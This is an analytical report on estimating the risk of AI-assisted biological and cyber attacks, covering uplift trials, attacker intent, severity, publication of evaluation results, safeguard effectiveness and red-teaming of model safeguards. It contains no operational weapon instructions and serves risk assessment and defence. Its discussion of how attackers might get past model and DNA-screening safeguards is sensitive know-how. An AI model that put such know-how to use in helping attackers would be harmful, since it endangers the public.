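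If each attempt by a graduate is ten times as likely to succeed and graduates make 33 times as many attempts, they cause 333 times as much harm. With Righetti's central values, the higher success rate alone adds about 7,000 deaths a year, the extra attempts alone add about 25,000, and the two together add about 260,000 (own arithmetic).

The table shows how badly a model could underestimate the risk if it raised ability without also raising intent. It is not evidence that the two rates do rise together, because Righetti set both by hand. The last row is also an extreme case, since one attempt per million is more than three times the top of his 90% interval for graduates.

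### How strong the link might be

One simple way to write the link is as a power:

*attempts per able person = baseline rate × (success rate / baseline success rate)^b*

If *b* is 0, the number of attempts doesn't depend on the success rate, and if *b* is 1, it rises in proportion to the success rate. A group's contribution to risk is proportional to its success rate raised to the power 1 + *b*.

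In Righetti's AI scenario, graduates' success rises elevenfold and their attempts double, which implies that *b* is ln 2 / ln 11, or 0.29. PhDs succeed 20 times as often as graduates and make 10 times as many attempts per able person, so comparing the two groups gives a higher *b* of ln 10 / ln 20, or 0.77. But PhDs differ from graduates in other ways, and Righetti gave them a higher attempt rate partly because he expected a link between success and attempts, so the second figure is hardly independent evidence of that link.

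The table shows the outcome under each value if AI raises graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% and does not change anyone else's (own calculation from Righetti's central values).

| Strength of the link (*b*) | Yearly attempts per million able graduates | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.47% |
| 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 0.77 | 0.19 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3.9% |

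Without AI the chance is 0.16%, so the same trial result could mean that the risk triples or that it rises more than twentyfold.

A simple model of choice leads to the same formula. Suppose people attempt an attack when their chance of success, multiplied by how much they want it, exceeds the effort required. Suppose also that desire relative to effort follows a Pareto distribution, so the share of people above any level is proportional to that level raised to the power −*b*. The share who try is then proportional to the chance of success raised to the power *b*. Halving the effort has the same effect as doubling the chance, so an AI system that only saved time would also attract attackers. If success became 20 times as likely and the attack took a quarter of the time, as in Righetti's comparison, attempts would multiply by about 3.5 if *b* is 0.29 (own arithmetic).

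In reality, people may switch less gradually than this. If a bomb remains the better option for nearly everyone, more laboratory help won't affect their choice until a virus becomes the better option, and then many could switch at once. Some of them would have carried out a different attack anyway, so not all the harm they do is extra.

The formula also uses true success rates, but attackers decide whether to act based on the success rates they expect. If would-be attackers are as optimistic about AI as the forecasters were before Active Site's trial, AI could already be raising the number of attempts, even if it provides little or no real uplift. Most of those attempts would fail, but some of the people encouraged by AI could have succeeded without it.

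The average for the whole population is a poor basis for estimating *b*. In Righetti's AI scenario, the attempt rate doubles among graduates and the least trained group, and stays the same among PhDs. Yet the overall rate per million able people falls from about 0.065 to 0.050 (own arithmetic), because most newly able people belong to groups with lower intent. Using the overall rate alone would lead to the wrong conclusion that easier attacks deter people.

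### A trial becomes more informative

If people attempt attacks more often when they are more likely to succeed, a trial that measures success also provides evidence about intent. With no link between success and attempts, laboratory success accounts for 21% of the variance in log expected deaths caused by graduates. The share rises to 32% if *b* is 0.29 and 50% if it is 0.77. I calculated these figures from Righetti's intervals. I assumed that his overall uncertainty about intent stays the same and that graduates know how likely they are to succeed, so the figures are on the high side.

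The link widens the estimate before the trial because high success rates and high attempt rates now tend to occur together. For graduates, the interval ratio for deaths rises from about 2,900 with no link to 4,700 with a link of 0.29. Learning the laboratory success rate exactly would cut the ratio to about 1,200 with no link and about 1,100 with the link.

The value of learning the uplift before making a decision can change more than this. In the safeguards example, even 10 points of uplift would not justify the $100 billion measure, because it would prevent only $80 billion of harm on average. Suppose that attempts double at 10 points, and that the example's estimate of harm per point didn't account for this. The measure would then prevent $160 billion of harm, and learning the uplift would be worth $12 billion a year instead of nothing. For the $20 billion safeguards, the value would rise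 only from $12 billion to $13.6 billion, and for the $2 billion safeguards it would stay at $1 billion (own arithmetic).

However, Righetti's figure of $100 billion for about 10 points already includes the extra attempts. An analyst who adds a link between ease of attack and number of attempts to that figure should lower the harm expected at 1 point to about $7 billion, rather than raise the harm at 10. The value of measuring uplift then stays the same at all of these prices. The link therefore makes a trial worth more than the independent model implies only if that model has left out the extra attackers.

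The strength of the link between uplift and the number of attempts is also unknown, and learning it can be valuable. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that attempts would double at 10 points of uplift or not rise at all. A perfect uplift study would be worth $4 billion a year in deciding whether to buy the $100 billion measure, and learning the strength of the link as well would add $2 billion. Learning only the strength of the link would be worth nothing, because without a finding of high uplift the government wouldn't buy the measure, however strong the link turned out to be (own arithmetic).

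### Can attackers' choices be inputs to a model?

Terrorism analysts were arguing about this well before language models. After the attacks of 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security built a computer model to rank 28 biological agents by risk. The model divided an attack into 17 stages, and experts supplied a probability for every decision the terrorists would make. The National Research Council reviewed the model in 2008 and advised against using it for decisions until the department had corrected it. One of the council's main objections was that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

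The National Academies' chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes a flaw in the department's model. If a discovery completely changed what experts believed about a biological agent's effects, the model's probability that terrorists would choose that agent would not change. A model of AI misuse has the same flaw if it increases attackers' ability but keeps the number of attempts fixed.

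The committee described three replacements. The first was a decision model in which attackers pick the option that serves them best. The second had three steps: the defender invests where the attacker can see it, the attacker responds, and the defender uses what it bought to cope with the attack. The third was a game between the two sides with random consequences. The committee said its approach would give a conservative estimate of risk, since it tests defences against a capable opponent without predicting what real terrorists will do. The estimate may be too conservative for lone attackers. Righetti cites research in which many of them told other people about their plans, which someone carefully choosing the best option would not do.

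In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues defended expert probabilities by arguing that every probability depends on current knowledge, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from earthquakes or reactor failures in this respect. Brown and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. If attackers avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely, they make the ranking wrong, and if they follow the ranking, they make even a random one right.

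Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can also do their own research. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker has two plans, one with a 30% chance of success and one with a 60% chance. A defender who expects the attacker to choose the better plan would put all its resources into stopping that one. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether the better plan will work, there is a 40% chance they will switch to the other. Splitting the defences would then save an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 if they were concentrated on the better plan.

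Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) responded, in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, that analysts can't consider knowledge that only the terrorists have. They also repeated the objection that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence can reverse a ranking of risks when the factors are correlated. A later National Academies review, *The Path Forward*, took a middle position. It recommended treating risk as a *function* of the three factors, with full allowance for how complicated each one is. A function, unlike a simple product, can let one factor depend on another.

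Brown and Cox are most persuasive about choosing which targets to protect, a problem in which the attacker can watch the defender and pick another target. But a fixed attempt rate is a tolerable starting point for estimating how much an AI system adds to risk, as long as the analyst adjusts it when the attack gets easier. Righetti does this by hand when he doubles the rate. Stating a value for *b* is slightly better, because other people can then see the assumption and dispute it.

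### When a test result does harm

Good's theorem about free evidence holds for a lone decision-maker because they can always ignore what they learn. The government can ignore a published finding of high uplift, but attackers who have seen it may still act on it.

How much this matters depends on how much the defender gains from the result. In the safeguards example, the evaluation has a 20% chance of finding an uplift of 10 points, and AI would then still add $20 billion of harm a year with the safeguards in place. If publishing that finding raised attempts by 1%, expected harm would rise by $0.04 billion a year. The table shows how much attempts would have to rise to cancel the benefit of measuring uplift (own arithmetic, counting only harm that AI adds).

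| Cost of safeguards | Value of learning uplift | Rise in attempts that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1bn | $0.05bn | About 1% |
| $2bn | $1.0bn | 25% |
| $20bn | $12bn | 300% |

Publishing is therefore hardest to justify for tests that were unlikely to change the government's decision. If the government would almost certainly use the safeguards anyway, the harm from attracting even a few more attackers could outweigh the benefit of publishing.

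A published result can also deter attackers. Brown and Cox argue that better-informed attackers may attack less because they can see that some plans aren't worth trying. When their imaginary attacker can research both plans, the chance of any attack falls from 100% to 72%, which they call the lowest risk in the example. But every remaining attack succeeds. Without research, the attacker always tries the better plan and succeeds 60% of the time, so research raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72% (own calculation).

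Something similar would happen with an uplift trial. Suppose the true success rate with AI is equally likely to be 1% or 11%, attackers expect the average of 6% unless they see a result, and *b* is 0.29. Publishing the result lowers the expected number of attempts by about 11%, because a low result discourages more people than a high one attracts. But it raises the expected number of successes by about 14%, because most attempts now happen when the success rate is 11%.

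That calculation leaves out the defenders. If a high result leads to safeguards that stop 80% of otherwise successful attacks, the expected number of successful attacks falls by 73% compared with running no test. The reduction is almost the same whether the developer publishes the result or acts on it in private (own arithmetic). On these numbers, publishing does little harm if safeguards follow, and the main question is whether publishing makes safeguards more likely.

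There are good reasons to publish the results of dangerous capability evaluations. Outsiders can't check a private result or press a developer to act on it. The National Research Council wanted documentation good enough for scientific peer review, even for a model of bioterrorism risk. Attackers may also learn less from publication than defenders do, because if an AI model is open to the public, attackers can try it for themselves.

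Nobody knows how much publicity affects attempts at biological attacks. Righetti cites studies suggesting that media coverage of suicides and mass shootings leads to imitation. He also cites research finding that the COVID-19 pandemic did not seem to make al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, even though it publicized the damage a virus can do far more widely than any trial could. Lone attackers may react differently.

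Developers can publish some of their findings and withhold the rest. Righetti published his estimates and reasoning in full for most factors, but left out which viruses might cause an epidemic and offered further details only to some decision-makers. A developer could do the same with a trial by releasing the success rates but keeping back the advice that helped people succeed. It could also wait until its safeguards are working, then publish the result with evidence about them. Brown and Cox point out that credible information about defences can deter attackers.

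## Where further research effort would help most

For a funder who can pay for one more study of AI misuse, the best choice is probably a good study of how well safeguards work, because it bears directly on what developers and governments can do. This is so even though most of the uncertainty in the biological estimates comes from how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm an attack would do. The next priority is repeated trials of how much AI helps attackers. Much of the best evidence on how many people would attempt an attack may already exist in government files.

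### Value minus cost

According to Jackson and colleagues, a funder should choose the study and sample size with the largest expected net benefit, which is the expected value of sample information (EVSI) minus the cost of the study.

To apply the rule to the safeguards example, suppose the government would not adopt the $20 billion safeguards unless it learned more. It can pay for a trial like Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million. The table shows this report's own calculations, which use the same beliefs about uplift as before and the assumed transfer error of 5 percentage points, and treat errors as normally distributed.

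| What the government pays for | Error in measured uplift | Value of the result per year |
|---|---|---|
| One trial, 76 people per group | 6.3 points | $6.4bn |
| One trial, unlimited people | 5.0 points | $7.8bn |
| Two trials with different people and tasks, 76 per group in each | 4.4 points | $8.5bn |

The second trial adds $2.1 billion a year, more than any number of extra participants in the first trial could add. The stakes in the example are invented, but the second trial would still pay for itself within a year if the true stakes were a thousandth as large. If the two trials shared half of their transfer variance, the second would add about $1.3 billion.

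For the $2 billion safeguards, the same trial is worth less than it costs, because it is so imprecise that almost no result would change the decision to require them.

Nobody can calculate an EVSI for most of the real candidates, because that requires a probability for every possible result of a study that hasn't been designed. A funder can still ask roughly how much of the uncertainty comes from a given factor, how much of that uncertainty a study could remove, whether anyone would decide differently afterwards, and what the study would cost.

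### How slowly the estimate narrows

In Righetti's baseline, the top of the 90% interval for yearly deaths is 240 times the bottom. The table shows this report's own calculations of what that ratio would become if research halved the log variance of one group of factors.

| Log variance halved for | Interval ratio for yearly deaths |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 240 |
| Ability | 162 |
| Intent and spread | 150 |
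| Severity | 135 |
| All three | 48 |

Halving a factor's log variance is ambitious for a research programme. If the top of the factor's interval is 100 times the bottom, as it is for intent among graduates, halving the log variance means narrowing that ratio to 26. Narrowing the interval for yearly deaths to a ratio of 10 would mean removing 82% of its log variance, which no plausible combination of studies would do.

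### Intent

Most research on intent consists of reading old cases. One database lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including 48 in which an individual sought a biological agent. The researcher Rose Hadshar built a smaller collection for Righetti's study and judged which people in it might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could. About two of these people had a science or engineering degree. Righetti's lowest rate for graduates, 0.01 attempts per million people a year, is based on those cases.

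With only two cases, the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 18 times the lower end, even if both cases are relevant and no others exist. With ten cases it would be about 3 times the lower end, but at two every 30 years, ten cases would take 150 years to accumulate (own arithmetic). That is too long to wait, so the extra cases have to come from records that researchers haven't seen.

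Public sources may miss many would-be attackers. They list about eight incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a poison made from castor beans, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that more than 10 people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the public figure. American state and local police have no general duty to report an ideologically motivated plot they stop themselves, and agencies may choose not to publicise the cases they know about. Righetti expects uncertainty about intent to be harder to narrow than uncertainty about the other factors, but says governments with private information may have more options.

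A government could let a few cleared researchers read its files, apply one definition of a serious attempt and publish only the resulting rate. This would cost little compared with a laboratory trial. The researchers would still have to judge which cases are relevant, since someone who wanted ricin may have had no interest in a virus. The rate also changes over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, so a careful estimate for one decade could be badly wrong for the next.

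The same files could show how long attackers persist, which matters because forecasters expect that most graduates who succeed will have worked for at least a year. Published cases suggest that between 5% and 45% of plotters keep going that long, while the forecasters estimated about 5%. There is so little evidence that Righetti checked his own estimate of 8% against studies of dieting, New Year's resolutions and gym membership.

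AI companies can study misuse in the conversations of people who ask their models for help, a source of evidence that nobody had before. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025, it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the tool against about 30 targets. Both reports describe particular cases, but a risk model requires a rate. To estimate one, companies would need to count serious attempts, state how many users they monitored, and define a serious attempt the same way each year.

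Such attempts are hard to find because they are so rare. Suppose that 100 people out of a billion users seriously seek help with a biological weapon, and that an automated filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. It would flag 90 real cases and about 100,000 innocent people (own arithmetic with invented numbers). Human reviewers would have to tell determined attackers from novelists, students and people testing the filter. The count would also leave out anyone who ran a model on their own computer, which people have a reason to do if they know a company is watching.

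Even so, this is the only source that could show whether attempts rise when a more helpful model comes out. That would help researchers estimate the link between uplift and intent, which past cases can't show because nearly all of them happened before these models existed.

### Severity

Righetti rates the evidence on severity as strong, but his interval for deaths per epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. The interval is wide because there is good evidence that epidemics vary enormously in size. Historians can improve the estimate of average deaths, but no study can establish in advance how many people a particular epidemic will kill.

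Righetti drew on three analyses of natural epidemics. The first covers epidemics since 1600 and implies about 2.2 million deaths for each year that an epidemic lasts. The second revises the first using modern data, leaves out the most extreme events, and implies 1.5 million. The third covers 20th-century influenza pandemics and gives about 20 million deaths per event. Without the third, most of the averages Righetti derived lie between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per event. When he also excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, they fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The average therefore depends heavily on events so large that the historical record contains very few of them.

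If the 90% interval for the average death toll per epidemic is 0.4 million to 4.5 million, its log variance is a little over a quarter of that of Righetti's interval for a single epidemic (own arithmetic). This means that roughly three-quarters of the uncertainty about severity, or slightly less, would remain until an epidemic had happened. Knowing the average exactly would cut the ratio of the upper to the lower end of the interval for yearly deaths from 240 to about 175, a smaller reduction than halving the log variance of ability would achieve.

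This matters less to a government than it seems to, because expected harm depends only on the average size of an epidemic. Research on severity would help most if it focused on the extreme tail and on whether natural epidemics are a fair guide to deliberate ones. An attacker might choose a virus because it is easy to make, which would tend to lower the toll, but might also avoid the mildest viruses, which would tend to raise it. The forecasters in Righetti's survey, especially the experts, thought deliberate epidemics were much less likely to kill over 100 million people than the historical data imply. They may have thought such a virus would be very hard to design.

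All of this is desk research and should be cheap. Part of it is only making sure that death counts are comparable. The analysis of epidemics since 1600 counts about 2.5 million recorded deaths from COVID-19 in its first 72 weeks, whereas excess deaths over three years were around 20 million. Mixing the two measures can introduce an eightfold error, separate from any error in judging the risk of terrorism.

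Righetti rates the evidence on whether a release would spread as weak, but he gives the probability a fairly narrow interval, 10% to 40%, so this factor contributes little to the variance. The forecasters were split into two camps on one of the main questions behind it, and he gave their answers little weight. If the interval should be wider, every ranking based on his variances understates this factor. It is still a poor candidate for open research, because knowing which viruses would spread is useful to attackers.

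### Uplift

Trials are the most expensive way to study uplift, but by less than people tend to assume. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. According to METR, the virology troubleshooting test that leading models now pass cost an estimated $0.4 million to create, and LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, cost $2.9 million. A benchmark can be rerun on every new model, but most biology benchmarks now remain useful for ruling out danger for only a few months.

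People who can run a trial are the scarcer resource. METR says the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, especially for operations. Active Site's team had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants. Someone also has to read hundreds of pages of conversation to find where a model gave bad advice. A permanent team could do this faster than a new one. It could also run a continuous trial, in which participants keep arriving and use whatever models are current. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government AI safety institutes could run them.

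The table compares such a trial with the best plausible study of intent or severity by showing how far each would narrow Righetti's interval for deaths caused by graduates without AI. It assumes that a trial on the virus task he modelled would estimate the success rate about as precisely as Active Site's trial did for its easier tasks, and that government files would raise the number of relevant cases from two to ten (own arithmetic).

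| Study | Interval ratio for deaths caused by graduates |
|---|---|
| None | 2,900 |
| Laboratory trial, if volunteers succeed exactly as often as attackers | 1,350 |
| Laboratory trial, if attackers' success could be three times higher or lower | 1,900 |
| Government files with ten relevant cases | 1,900 |
| Settling the average severity of an epidemic | 2,000 |

Intent adds more uncertainty to the risk estimate than laboratory success does, but a trial could remove most of the uncertainty about laboratory success, while studying ten cases would remove only about a third of the uncertainty about intent. The trial loses this advantage if results from volunteers could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction when applied to real attackers. Nobody knows whether this transfer error is that large, so research on it deserves as much attention as another measurement. For example, a trial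 could give some participants months of practice with AI, or pay much larger rewards for success, and measure how much uplift changes.

A trial also has the disadvantage of needing to be repeated, because its results go out of date with each generation of models. But developers can act on each new result, and a trial of people using AI, unlike old case files or the history of pandemics, provides some evidence about the risk that AI adds.

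Trials with experts are probably more valuable than further trials with novices. People with doctorates account for about three-quarters of Righetti's baseline risk, and there is hardly any laboratory evidence on how much AI helps them. They are hard to recruit, but a trial would need fewer of them because they succeed more often. Detecting a doubling in the success rate from 20% to 40% takes about 85 people per group, while detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the rate in Active Site's internet group, takes about 350 (own arithmetic, for 90% power and a one-sided test for improvement). If the experts worked on new weapons, the researchers would also have to keep dangerous results secure. METR recommends piloting such designs now, so that the methods are ready when needed.

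Cheaper proxies could fill the gaps between trials if researchers knew how well the proxies predicted trial results. If a proxy's scores are linearly related to laboratory uplift, with a correlation of *r* across models, knowing a model's score removes a share *r²* of the variance in uplift. A correlation of 0.7 removes about half, and 0.3 removes only 9%. Estimating *r* takes trial results for several models. Testing one model a year would provide five data points in five years, and the earliest models would be irrelevant by then. Testing several models in each trial would be much quicker, although each model would still need enough participants using it.

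### How well safeguards work

The safeguards example assumed that safeguards remove 80% of the harm AI adds, but nobody has measured that share. Murray and colleagues complain that the usual practice, in which a capability result triggers a set of safeguards, gives no way of knowing how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough. Righetti expects that filtering conversations, removing dangerous material from training data, and restricting who can use a model will reduce the risk substantially, but he does not estimate by how much.

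Suppose a second set of safeguards also costs $2 billion a year and is equally likely to remove 50% or 95% of the harm. On average it removes 72.5%, so the government prefers the first set, which removes 80%. If a study showed that the second set removes 95%, the government would switch and prevent another $3.45 billion of harm a year. The study has a 50% chance of showing this, so knowing the second set's effectiveness exactly is worth about $1.7 billion a year. In the same example, learning uplift, intent and severity exactly is worth $1.5 billion combined (own arithmetic).

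The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. When two safeguards cost the same, the one that removes more harm is the better choice at every level of intent and severity. A study can therefore show which to choose even if nobody knows how many terrorists there are. A study is less valuable if the government is considering only one set of safeguards and that set is cheap. With $23 billion of expected harm, safeguards costing $2 billion are worth having if they remove 9% of it, and few studies would find a smaller reduction.

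An uplift trial could directly measure the share of uplift that safeguards remove by comparing three groups: one with only the internet, one with the public version of a model, and one with the same model without safeguards. If the groups succeeded 6%, 8% and 16% of the time, AI would add 10 percentage points without safeguards and 2 with them, so safeguards would remove 80% of the uplift. But with 76 people in each group, the 2-point estimate would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the trial could hardly distinguish an 80% reduction from a 20% one (own arithmetic). And if uplift without safeguards is close to zero, as it may have been for mid-2025 models, safeguards have almost no uplift to remove.

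Red-teaming is more practical. Testers with different levels of skill would try to get dangerous help from a protected model, and researchers would record how many succeed, how long they take and how good the help is. Developers already do some of this, but there is no shared protocol that lets outsiders compare one company's safeguards with another's. Researchers also lack evidence on how much effort real attackers would make before giving up or moving to an unprotected model.

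Research should also measure how well safeguards outside AI companies work. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, and these checks apply whichever AI model a customer has used, including models that anyone can download. When Righetti asked what share of graduates could get past such obstacles where screening is voluntary, the median expert said about 10%. A large group of experts gave much higher figures, and some cited private red-team studies. Part of this disagreement may exist only because some experts have seen results that others have not. Researchers could resolve that part by publishing the pass rate and giving the details only to the DNA companies and regulators.

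Researchers also need to measure the financial costs of safeguards and the harm they do to legitimate users, since the break-even uplift depends directly on both. A filter that blocks a virologist's legitimate question does harm even if that harm never appears in a company's accounts. METR advises developers to build and test safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, partly because early use reveals these mistakes and gives developers time to reduce them. It also suggests working out in advance which results would trigger which safeguards. This takes almost no effort and reveals any planned study whose result would not affect the choice of safeguards.

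### Cyber attacks can be counted

Research priorities are different for cyber attacks because the attacks are frequent. In *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access), Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (2026) counts the reports it received from businesses:

| Month in 2026 | Reports of leaks through unauthorised access |
|---|---|
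| April | 166 |
| May | 163 |
| June | 185 |
| July | 212 |
| August | 235 |
| September | 303 |
| 1–16 October | 830 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's and nine times April's, a rise that chance can't explain. By comparison, Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the whole of the previous fiscal year. If reports arrived independently, April's 166 alone would be enough to estimate the underlying rate with a 90% interval whose upper end is about 1.3 times its lower end. With three decades of biological cases, the upper end is still 18 times the lower end (own arithmetic).

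The same figures contain a little information about severity. Leaks affected a cumulative 260 million people, about twice Japan's population, because many people were affected more than once. Six of the 2,094 incidents exposed over 10 million people each, so they account for at least 23% of the total (own arithmetic). A few huge incidents account for much of the harm here as well, but six in half a year is enough to start estimating how often they happen.

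The number of reports can differ from the number of attacks because a company and its contractor may both report one incident. The October figures are also preliminary, and the total excludes finance, telecommunications and government bodies. The bigger gap is the lack of data on what caused the rise. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the news site Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but the commission's table doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

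British evidence has arrived almost as fast. On 3 November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials saw software companies fixing far more security flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber agency, had seen such a rise since September. The agency therefore took up to two or three months to recognise the change, and its announcement, as Martin reports it, included no count. Still, an analyst who predicted in October that AI would not increase attacks would have had good reason to doubt that by December, whereas someone who makes the same prediction about engineered epidemics may never learn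 whether it was right.

The NCSC also said that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked, and that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. A test of whether AI helps people complete harder attacks could miss most of these gains, so cyber evaluations should also measure the cost and time per attack, which determine how many attacks a criminal can carry out.

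Cyber researchers lack detailed data. Murray and colleagues wanted data on failed attacks as well as successful ones, but attackers mostly reveal their successes, and victims can report only what they detect and often prefer to stay silent. The team found little on how success rates vary with the attacker's skill and the strength of the defence, how many attackers there are, or how often each one tries. Sources gave widely different values for the same statistic, and figures more than a year old may no longer apply. The team's models also leave out how defenders would respond to AI, including by using it themselves.

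Security companies, insurers and government agencies hold much of that information. A standard incident form that recorded whether the attacker used AI, how far the attack got and what stopped it would provide thousands of observations a year. The data would be imperfect because investigators often can't tell whether AI was involved. AI companies' logs can't fill the whole gap, since many attackers use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers, according to the NCSC. Uplift trials can't fill it either, because nobody could run a realistic trial of elite state hackers attacking espionage targets, as Murray and colleagues note. For cyber, spending another million dollars on collecting and sharing incident data would probably achieve more than spending it on another benchmark.

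### Do developers measure the wrong thing?

Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant, argues in *How to Measure Anything* (2007) that organisations tend to measure least what matters most, a pattern he calls the "measurement inversion". He calculated the value of learning each uncertain quantity in the business cases for a series of proposed IT investments. For most quantities, that value was zero. The valuable ones were typically quantities that clients had barely studied, such as whether the project would be cancelled and how many people would use the finished system. The clients had put much of their effort into estimating costs.

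Developers test capabilities with every major release, but the public evidence on intent among graduates consists of about two cases.

One reply is that developers measure uplift because they can measure it and act on it. A company can run a trial of its own model and change the model's safeguards if uplift is large. It has no access to police files and can't reduce the number of people who want to cause an epidemic. This explains well why companies test what they do. The rule of value minus cost partly supports their choice, since a cheap study of a moderately important factor can be worth more than a study of a very important one that has no real chance of succeeding.

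The reply doesn't justify everyone else's neglect of intent. A government can act on findings about intent even if it can't change intent. If it learned that serious attempts were ten times as common as it had thought, it could require stronger safeguards. Governments hold the records and also decide on expensive safeguards. For those decisions, learning the harm per point of uplift is slightly more valuable than learning the uplift itself.

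Hubbard's criticism applies more to the neglect of safeguards than to the neglect of intent. In the example with $2 billion safeguards, perfect knowledge of uplift and perfect knowledge of harm per point are worth almost the same, so developers who concentrate on uplift are not measuring the wrong thing. But they can also measure how well their safeguards work, using their own models and staff, and act on the results immediately. The reason given for measuring uplift applies equally to measuring safeguards. Because developers have an incentive not to publish unflattering results, a government or a group of companies has good reason to pay independent testers to compare different developers' safeguards.
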